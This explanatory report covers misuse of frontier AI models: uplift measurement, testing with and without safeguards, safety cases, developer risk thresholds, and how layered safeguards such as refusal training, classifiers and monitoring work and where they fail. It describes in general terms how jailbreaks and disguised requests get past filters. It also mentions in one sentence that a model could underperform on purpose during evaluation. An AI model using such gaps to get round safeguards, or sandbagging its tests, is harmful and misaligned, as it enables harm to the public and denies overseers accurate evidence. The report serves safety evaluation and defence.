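# Misuse of frontier AI models when safeguards are bypassed: routes, uplift and testable risk claims

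## What misuse, safeguards and uplift mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose language models of their day, such as those in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. People use them to write software, explain scientific papers and draft letters, but the same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or make a poison. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. It does not include accidents or harm that an AI agent causes on its own initiative. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, defines misuse risk similarly and treats risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size.

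A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model's users from getting harmful help, such as training the model to refuse or closing the accounts of people who keep asking. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls such measures "mitigations" and reports that developers typically layer several of them. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Jailbreaking differs from stealing a model's parameters because it abuses access that the developer granted.

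A bicycle thief illustrates the remaining terms. To profit from a theft, he has to find an unattended bicycle, defeat the lock, ride off unnoticed and sell the bicycle. That sequence, from intention to harm, is his misuse pathway. His baseline is the tools, information and weaker models he already has, including bolt cutters and online videos about locks. When he asks a chatbot how to open a particular lock, the safeguard makes it refuse. He bypasses the safeguard by rewording the question until the chatbot answers. The uplift is the increase in his chance, speed or scale of stealing bicycles, compared with what he could have done without the chatbot. If his bolt cutters can cut that lock in ten seconds, the uplift is roughly zero, even if the chatbot's answer was good.

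### The baseline decides how much an answer adds

Uplift is a counterfactual measure that compares an attempt made with the model to the same attempt by the same person without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out an experimental design for measuring it with at least three conditions: people work on a task with search engines and documentation but no AI, the model works alone, and people work with the model. Uplift is the difference in results between people with the model and people without it. The model-alone condition shows whether people contributed anything or only relayed the model's output. The control group needs web search because otherwise the model would get credit for facts that anyone can look up.

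Much published testing lacks such a control group. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team exercises, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, tend to end as soon as harmful text appears. The reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools, so we can't tell how much uplift a model provides just because testers extracted dangerous material from it.

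The answer also changes over time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded, on the evidence then available, that the information in the public language models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack over internet access alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, reports that major developers have since released some models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Being unable to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than measuring it, but the 2024 conclusion can no longer be applied to newer models without new evidence.

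NIST advises assessors to include existing AI models in the baseline. If a model that anyone can download already gives the same answer, then bypassing a better-guarded model adds little. This approach is reasonable, but it can obscure how small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the model before it. Each increase looks modest, but after six releases the chance has nearly tripled (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). The increase over the previous model is relevant to deciding whether to release a particular model, while the cumulative increase is relevant to judging how much danger language models have added altogether. A claim about uplift that doesn't state its baseline could refer to either.

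Organisations also use the word "uplift" in different ways, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute reserves it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participant. The word also implies a gain, but a trial can find no effect or a negative one, since people sometimes follow bad advice.

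### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability $p_0$ without the model and $p_1$ with it. Relative uplift is the ratio $p_1/p_0$, and absolute uplift is the difference $p_1 - p_0$. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the chance of success and adds 0.2 percentage points, or two extra successes per thousand attempts. A rise from 30% to 50% multiplies the chance by about 1.7 and adds 20 percentage points, or 200 extra successes per thousand. The second rise has the smaller relative uplift but adds a hundred times as much harm if every success does equal damage.

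Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio $U = \mathrm{HAI}/\mathrm{H}$, the performance of human and AI together divided by the performance of the human alone. It has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks they score in different ways. It breaks down when the person could do nothing unaided, because H is then zero and U is infinite. They propose treating an infinite value as a flag for a novel capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. This makes sense as a warning, but it doesn't measure the size of the uplift, since a person who goes from no chance of success to one in a million gets the same infinite score as a person who goes from no chance to certainty.

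Published uplift results are often ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, compares several studies. It lists a trial with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a computer-based study in which novices became 4.16 times as accurate, and a study that found no gain on its main outcome but a modest benefit on intermediate steps. A ratio of 4.16 could mean a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%. Accuracy on a computer-based task is also different from the probability of completing a weapon, so none of these ratios converts directly into a change in risk.

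Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) take the absolute approach in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They estimate the expected harm in a world where the developer has released an assistant with its safeguards on, and subtract the expected harm in a world without that assistant. The harm might be measured in deaths or financial damage per year. Because this calculation covers a whole population of attackers, it includes people who would not have attempted an attack without the model, whom a comparison of success rates misses. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack and 0.1% succeed, which gives an average of one success a decade. If a model triples the success rate and also draws in 100 more people a year, expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.6 a year. Existing attackers account for 0.2 of the increase and newcomers for 0.3. A trial that recruits volunteers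 and assigns them the task can measure the improved success rate, but it cannot count newcomers.

### Who gets the help, and what kind of help it is

Assessments commonly distinguish a few kinds of actor. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A skilled individual, such as a microbiologist or a professional programmer, has relevant training but works without an organisation's support. An organised group, such as a criminal gang, can pool money and divide the labour. A state has laboratories, salaried staff and years to work on a project. These categories are rough, since a well-funded gang may lack skill, but they help assessors avoid mistaking one actor's uplift for another's. NIST gives the example of automated searching for software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a state might use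 so differently that each needs its own analysis.

Novices have the most room to improve, but they are poorly equipped to use a model's help because they may not know which question to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Experts can ask precise questions and catch errors, but they already know most of what the model could offer, so it may save them only a little time. Helping experts can still be dangerous, because someone with a 30% chance of success needs only a small relative gain to add more risk than a novice who triples a negligible chance. Results for one population do not transfer to the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues more broadly that a single study is informative about one configuration of people, task, setting and model, and that its conclusions should stay within that scope.

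A second distinction is between added ability and added speed or volume. A fraudster who writes 20 letters a day, of which one in a hundred works, finds a victim every five days. If a model lets him send 2,000 letters a day at the same success rate, he finds 20 victims a day. His letters are no more convincing, so a test that compared one letter written with the model to one written without it would show no uplift. For a weapon capable of mass casualties, whether the actor can finish at all matters most, because a single success is a catastrophe.

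The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods of cyberattack and had seldom created new kinds. It cautioned that better detection could also explain part of the rise in recorded attacks. It also judged that some of the people who steal data and credentials would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, which means the model supplies their ability to attack.

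### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members typically assess a model in two stages. They first check whether it crosses a capability threshold, a preset level of ability that requires stronger protection. If it does, they apply safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each stage requires a different version of the model.

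The pre-mitigation model has no safeguards and refuses nothing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers often train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so a pre-mitigation version may not exist unless they deliberately build a "helpful-only" one. The post-mitigation model has safeguards and is the version the public normally uses.

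Testing the pre-mitigation model estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, whether gained by jailbreaking the model, retraining it through a service the developer offers, or stealing its parameters. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, this is the most important estimate. The test does not measure how hard it is to reach the model's abilities through the guarded product, and the estimate can be too low if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do.

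Testing the post-mitigation model shows how it responds to dangerous requests with its safeguards in place, including requests meant to get around them. But testers can't tell from a refusal how much dangerous knowledge the model has. The test also gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and testers can't try methods that nobody has invented yet.

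FAR.AI, the research organisation where Bowen and colleagues work, therefore wants companies to report both results. Their argument rests on the four ways in which the results can combine:

| Dangerous abilities without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe to release, even as open weights |
| None found | Weak | Possibly safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
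| Found | Strong | Possibly safe as a restricted online service; no open weights, and tight security against theft |
| Found | Weak | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

FAR.AI tried the scheme on four models from 2024 and published the results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. The researchers had no access to the pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time but scored only 55% and 45% on knowledge, so a successful bypass of o1 would have given access to more knowledge.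 The knowledge test alone would miss the difference in risk between GPT-4o and o1, and the compliance test alone would miss the difference between o1 and the other two models. FAR.AI acknowledges that its cut-offs (60% for knowledge, 20% for compliance) were arbitrary, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the value of the case lies in its method.

In early 2025, practice fell well short of the proposal. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested both versions and that independent evaluators mostly tested the version with safeguards. Models still refused some requests even in cybersecurity tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", so the scores may have understated their abilities.

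Even both results together do not measure uplift, because neither test has to involve a person attempting a harmful task or a comparison with what that person could do unaided.

### From a bypass to harm

Bypassing a safeguard adds to harm only if the help it unlocks is accurate, the actor can use it, and it removes an obstacle that mattered. In the case of the bicycle thief, the chatbot may describe the wrong lock, or it may give instructions that he cannot follow or that require tools he cannot get. Or he may have nobody to sell the bicycle to, so getting past the lock would not help him.

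The last condition is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear in a transcript of a jailbroken model. NIST observes that serious harms often require a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model provides. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a biological agent can't cause harm until someone physically tests and releases it.

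How much a model raises an actor's chance of success can depend heavily on which obstacle it helps with. Suppose a pathway has three steps, and an actor who reaches them has a 50%, 50% and 0.4% chance of completing each one, respectively. The chance of completing all three is the product, 0.1%. A model that makes the first step certain doubles this to 0.2%. A model that instead raises the third step from 0.4% to 1.2%, a gain of less than one percentage point, triples it to 0.3%. If the third step is impossible for this actor, even perfect help with the other two leaves the chance of completing the pathway at zero.

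## Turning a general worry into a claim that can be tested

"The model could help hackers" is true of any model that can write code, and of a search engine. No test result could contradict it, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model or how heavily to guard it. An evaluator can make it testable by specifying everything it leaves open. Developers usually have to defend a model's safety, so the example here is a claim that a model does *not* give a particular person a particular ability. The model in the example, Model M, and its numbers are fictional.

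### From "hackers" to one sentence

The word "hackers" covers everyone from teenagers to intelligence agencies, so this example uses one person with general computing skills, no security training and less than $30,000 to spend. The harm could also be anything from a defaced website to a blackout, so the example uses cutting off a town's water supply for a day. To do that, this person has to choose a water company, find a flaw in its software, turn the flaw into a working attack, reach the controls and keep the staff from restoring service. The model might help at any of these steps. Each step needs its own claim, and the claim here is about finding the flaw.

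The baseline is web search, free security tools and the open-weight models available on 1 October 2026. Without a date, the baseline would shift whenever someone released a better open-weight model.

The evaluator also has to state what access the attacker has. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A claim about what "the model" can do for a hacker could be true of one form and false of the other. In the example the safeguards are off, so the claim has to hold even if an attacker bypasses them completely.

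An evaluator can't let volunteers attack a real water company, so it uses a proxy task, a safe exercise that stands in for the dangerous one. Volunteers get eight hours to look for flaws in 20 programs on isolated computers, and their score is the share of programs in which they find the flaw. To set the threshold, the evaluator gives the same exercise to apprentice security testers who have the baseline tools but not Model M. Their average score, 45%, becomes the threshold. If untrained people with Model M do that well, the model has in effect raised them to the skill level of a more dangerous class of attacker.

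The last component is the result that would refute the claim. Suppose 60 untrained volunteers use Model M and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of their average is then 20/√60 ≈ 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either side. An average below 40% supports the claim, an average above 50% refutes it, and anything in between leaves it open. With 15 volunteers the interval would be about twice as wide, and any average from roughly 35% to 55% would leave the claim open. The finished sentence is:

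> With its safeguards switched off, Model M does not make a lone person with general computing skills, no security training and less than $30,000 as good as an apprentice security tester at finding the software flaws needed to cut off a town's water supply. Sixty such people, given eight hours, Model M, web search, free security tools and the open-weight models available on 1 October 2026, will average less than the 45% that apprentices score on the same 20 exercises without Model M. The claim is refuted if the 95% confidence interval for their average lies wholly above 45%.

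A control group of untrained people should also do the exercises without Model M, because the threshold alone doesn't show how much the model contributed. If the control group averages 42%, an average of 51% with the model would refute the claim even though the model had added only nine percentage points.

### The 2024 template for cyber risk

This claim is still a long way from "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", which is what a developer needs to know before release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps in between. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system's risk is acceptable. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

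Goemans and colleagues build their case from claims, evidence and two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, which must together cover everything that matters. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a testable one, and works only if the two are similar enough. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", the known ways a step in the argument could fail.

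Goemans and colleagues begin by splitting cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which do not. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an actor, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tests the AI model on at least the risk models that demand the least skill. If the AI model cannot enable even these, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

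This inference fails if the developer has overlooked a risk model, for example because a government keeps the attack method secret. It can also fail if a task's difficulty for people doesn't match its difficulty for a model. Language models have uneven abilities, and one that fails a beginner's exercise might still do well at a task specialists find hard.

A developer can't list novel attacks in advance, so its safety case relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the argument and an emergency plan for taking the model offline to deal with them. But harm may spread faster than the developer can notice it, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If it has released the model's parameters, it cannot withdraw them.

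The next step is to turn risk models into proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a test system, so a computer can score the result. A model's failure at these exercises is informative only if they resemble the real work and the pass marks match what real attackers can do. Evaluators can check both by asking experts or by testing people of known skill, but a paid volunteer may lack a criminal's determination. A developer eager to release its model also has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. And scoring abilities separately can miss what the model achieves when it combines them.

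The final step is to gather evidence that the model cannot do the tasks. Evaluators can let people work with the model, or they can have it attempt the tasks as an agent, with or without human hints. The choice matters because a fairly skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent than by conversing with the model. A low score shows inability only if the testers drew out everything the model can do, which may require better instructions, added tools and further training on examples of success. Even then, a state may get more out of the model because it may own training data that the testers lack. A model could also in theory underperform on purpose, although Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They recommend conservative thresholds that leave a margin for these errors.

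The template treats each claim as either true or false, a limitation that Goemans and colleagues list among the problems for further research. Small doubts add up over a long argument: if a case depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. If any of them is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe. The template also measures uplift as a rise in skill, so it would miss an increase in the number of attacks.

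### Inability and safeguards

The template is based on inability, the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The early sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) has the same basis and lists capability "red lines" that the model must not have crossed. An argument from safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues call "control", is based on the claim that existing protections keep the model from causing the harm even if it has the dangerous ability.

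An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. It still applies if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its parameters, but it fails once models become capable enough. An argument from safeguards can still work for a very capable model, but it depends on how well the protections hold up against attackers who keep adapting, and a thief can run a stolen copy without the classifiers or account bans. Evaluators can check an inability argument by testing the pre-mitigation model. To check an argument from safeguards, they need to test the product with its protections in place and measure how quickly the developer catches misuse.

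OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of the models' own limitations, and that it would soon need reliable safeguards. It proposed three claims a developer might make about malicious users: they cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or only trustworthy people have access. A reliable jailbreak would refute the first claim, a long campaign that nobody noticed would refute the second, and a criminal who passed the vetting would refute the third.

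### How developers word their thresholds

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is unable to cause harm. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine of them.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it needs strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open a new kind of route to such harm, and it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons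 (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the one in the table comes from version 3.0 of its framework.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
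| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a complete production cycle without human intervention | Not stated |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Not stated | Larger-scale attacks, through automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Existing bottlenecks |
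| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a broad goal | Working attacks on unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Significant" help in obtaining and deploying weapons with serious catastrophic potential | Not stated |
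| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | No generative AI |

An evaluator can test some of this wording directly by recruiting people with science degrees, checking whether a piece of attack code works and recording whether a human intervened. The dated baselines are also concrete, and they capture the cumulative gain from successive models. They are awkward in practice, though, because a trial of OpenAI's biology threshold would have to keep the control group from using anything newer than 2021.

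Other words have no agreed threshold. Two evaluators could agree that a model raised novices' success rate from 2% to 4% and still disagree about whether the help was "meaningful", or agree on how many systems a model had broken into and disagree about whether that was "many".

A precisely worded claim can still be impossible to test. Anthropic specifies that the team in CB-2 might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, that the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and that the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But nobody can ethically ask such a team to build the weapon. Google DeepMind's "expected harm" is a number in principle, but no trial can measure it directly.

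OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. It then decides whether the model has reached that level by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for strong arguments instead. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most other developers. Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a holistic judgment, but someone still has to decide which benchmark and cut-off indicate danger.

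### Anthropic's claim about known weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a real claim of this kind. The actor is an individual or small group with modest resources. The harm is a catastrophe from a known chemical or biological weapon, and the report gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. The model would contribute by filling gaps in knowledge and skill that the public internet leaves. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

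It uses both kinds of argument to reach that rating. It relies on limited capabilities for weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, and on a stronger set of protections called ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen.

Part of the evidence has nearly every component of a testable claim. In a controlled trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, the other group had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic set its threshold at 2.8 times the control group's score. The overall rating of "very low" is much harder to test, because it has no number attached and it is hard to name anything short of an actual attack that would refute it.

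Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, rather than on Opus 4.6, and it applies ASL-3 to any model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It says even strong results are hard to translate into an estimate of danger because it does not know enough about who the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests are proxies.

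The access part of the claim later proved weak. In February, Anthropic described two large arrangements that let customers use its models without the classifiers, and put other exemptions at a few hundred users. The August 2026 edition of the report disclosed a much larger gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled actors in CB-1. The disclosure doesn't show that anyone misused the access, but an argument that relies on safeguards applies only to the traffic they run on.

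### What "cannot rule out" means

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for ASL-3, although it could still rule it out for Claude Sonnet 4. It did not say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for known weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2025, when it applied its High safeguards for biology and chemistry to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level.

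In Anthropic's trial, two models fell on different sides of this line. The control group scored 25%, so the threshold of 2.8 times that score was 70%. The group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, well short of 70% even at the top of its range. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which is below the threshold, but 70% is within the margin of error if that is what the ± represents. Anthropic had other evidence, including red-teaming by biosecurity specialists, but this result alone would have justified treating the two models differently.

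A larger trial would narrow the margin of error, but it would not change the fact that proxy tasks usually cover abilities that are necessary for causing harm but not sufficient for it. Although a model that fails them lacks something an attacker needs, passing doesn't show that a model would be useful for the many parts of the work that the tests leave out.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the proxy tests 99% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after each result is:

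$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.6\%$$

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 29\%$$

A fail nearly rules out that the model is dangerous, while a pass barely changes the estimated probability. But a fail is this reassuring only if the testing is thorough. If poor testing meant that a dangerous model passed only 70% of the time, a fail would lower the probability of danger only to about 16%. OpenAI accordingly treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

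A developer left with a 29% chance of danger has to decide on safeguards before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Precaution is reasonable even when danger is less likely than not, because missing safeguards could contribute to mass casualties, while unnecessary ones cost money and block some legitimate work. But once a developer has decided to protect all its strongest models, it has less reason to find out how dangerous they are. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result could change the level of protection. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it leaves the most capable models with the least direct evidence about uplift.

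### The latest determinations

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model, after Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

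Evaluators could test the claim this directly because a model can carry out much of a dangerous cybersecurity task on an isolated computer, whereas in biology they can only test proxies. OpenAI still had to judge that the targets it tested were enough to represent "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

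In late October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, the second model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, with the protections built for Astra (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). It costs a tenth as much per token as Astra and is available to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. Models that meet the Critical threshold can therefore be widely available, and OpenAI's argument for releasing them rests on safeguards.

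Anthropic has no corresponding label, because none of the capability thresholds in its July 2026 policy covers cyberattacks. On weapons, it now acts as though its models have crossed CB-1 but does not think they have reached CB-2, according to the trading platform Webull's summary of Anthropic's August report. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, has the same status. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that finding, notes that most of it comes from exercises with human red-teamers, in which the model failed to offer strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. This is an inability argument of the kind Goemans and colleagues described, but it depends more on experts' assessments than on a score.

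### Developers grade their own models

In all these cases, the company that wanted to sell the model also set the threshold, chose the tests and decided whether the model had passed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each risk report.

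The companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic's earlier policy based its upper weapons threshold on help for moderately resourced state programmes, but Anthropic has since replaced this with the CB-2 wording about scarce specialists. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it designated Astra two weeks later.

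One reply is that developers have sometimes judged themselves harshly. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, to its own disadvantage. This is evidence of good faith in that case, though a company may also benefit from announcing that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Another reply is that publishing the reasoning lets outsiders criticize it. METR did so in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of Anthropic's February report. With access to some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the August edition with revealing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Publication provides a check, but outsiders depend on what the company chooses to reveal, and it doesn't have to accept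 their conclusions.

Formal outside review would be stronger. Anthropic's policy requires it only when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research omits information important for judging the risk, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Crossing CB-2 alone would not trigger a review. Anthropic has promised that the reviewers will have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. It also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough.

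Rules that apply to every developer could limit each developer's freedom to define its own test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set measurable risk tiers, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but as METR quotes them, both let developers write their own. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed common thresholds for the whole industry in November 2026. The first would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and would be measured partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published such figures for its own models, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες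 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026).

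## How safeguards work and how they are circumvented

Once a developer can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, its safety argument depends on safeguards. A hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and answers users over the internet, usually has several safeguards. They act at different times and use different information, so a method that gets past one may fail against the next.

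### One request through a hosted model

When someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily between people, the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. After its initial training, a model will try to answer almost anything, so the developer trains it further, using examples of suitable refusals and ratings of its answers by people or other models. The model then answers, partly answers or refuses each request based on the text of the conversation and any instructions from the company whose product it runs in. Refusal training relies on harmful requests resembling those the model learned to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place, so a model that fails to recognise a harmful request can answer it as competently as any other request.

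An input classifier is a separate program that scores a request for signs of danger and blocks it if the score is too high. It may be a general language model instructed to look for harmful content, which is quick to set up but adds cost and delay to every exchange. A classifier trained only for this job takes longer to build but costs less to run. A linear probe, which applies a simple formula to the numbers inside the main model as it processes the request, costs even less. It can sometimes detect a problem when the words look innocent, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. None of these methods can detect a harmful purpose that leaves no sign in the material they score.

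An output classifier scores the model's answer and can stop it partway through a sentence. This helps against disguised requests, because the user still needs a usable answer, and that answer may reveal what the user hid in the question. But the classifier relies on dangerous answers looking dangerous by themselves, and a correct explanation of ordinary laboratory practice doesn't, even if the user plans to apply it to a pathogen.

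If the exchange gets through, the developer may still find it later. Automated systems search stored conversations for patterns that no single exchange reveals, and human reviewers judge the doubtful cases. Reviewers handle ambiguity better than classifiers do, but they are slow and can't take back an answer the user already has. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records, and some business customers have arrangements under which it keeps none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company found on its own service, describes a platform for life scientists that used such an arrangement to hide what its customers were asking.

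A developer that detects misuse can close the account or, in serious cases, call the police. OpenAI banned people who had asked its chatbot about poisons and bioweapons but did not report them to the police, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, and US law doesn't generally require it to do more. A ban without a police report only works if the person can't easily come back. Identity checks are meant to make returning harder, but they depend on the verified person being the one who uses the model. Anthropic can require these checks when it detects signs of resold access or of users in countries it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail them.

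A vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask the question about the virus, so developers offer vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Access then depends more on the person or institution than on the exact wording of a request. This approach relies on good vetting and on approved users guarding their accounts. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could require security measures from these users and monitor them more closely, although close monitoring may be unsuitable for confidential work. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's classifiers did not run, access had spread far beyond properly vetted users.

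Layering helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. If each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten and their errors are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguise works against all three, the figure is closer to one in ten. Testing each layer separately can't distinguish these two situations.

### Disguise, gradual steering and false authorisation

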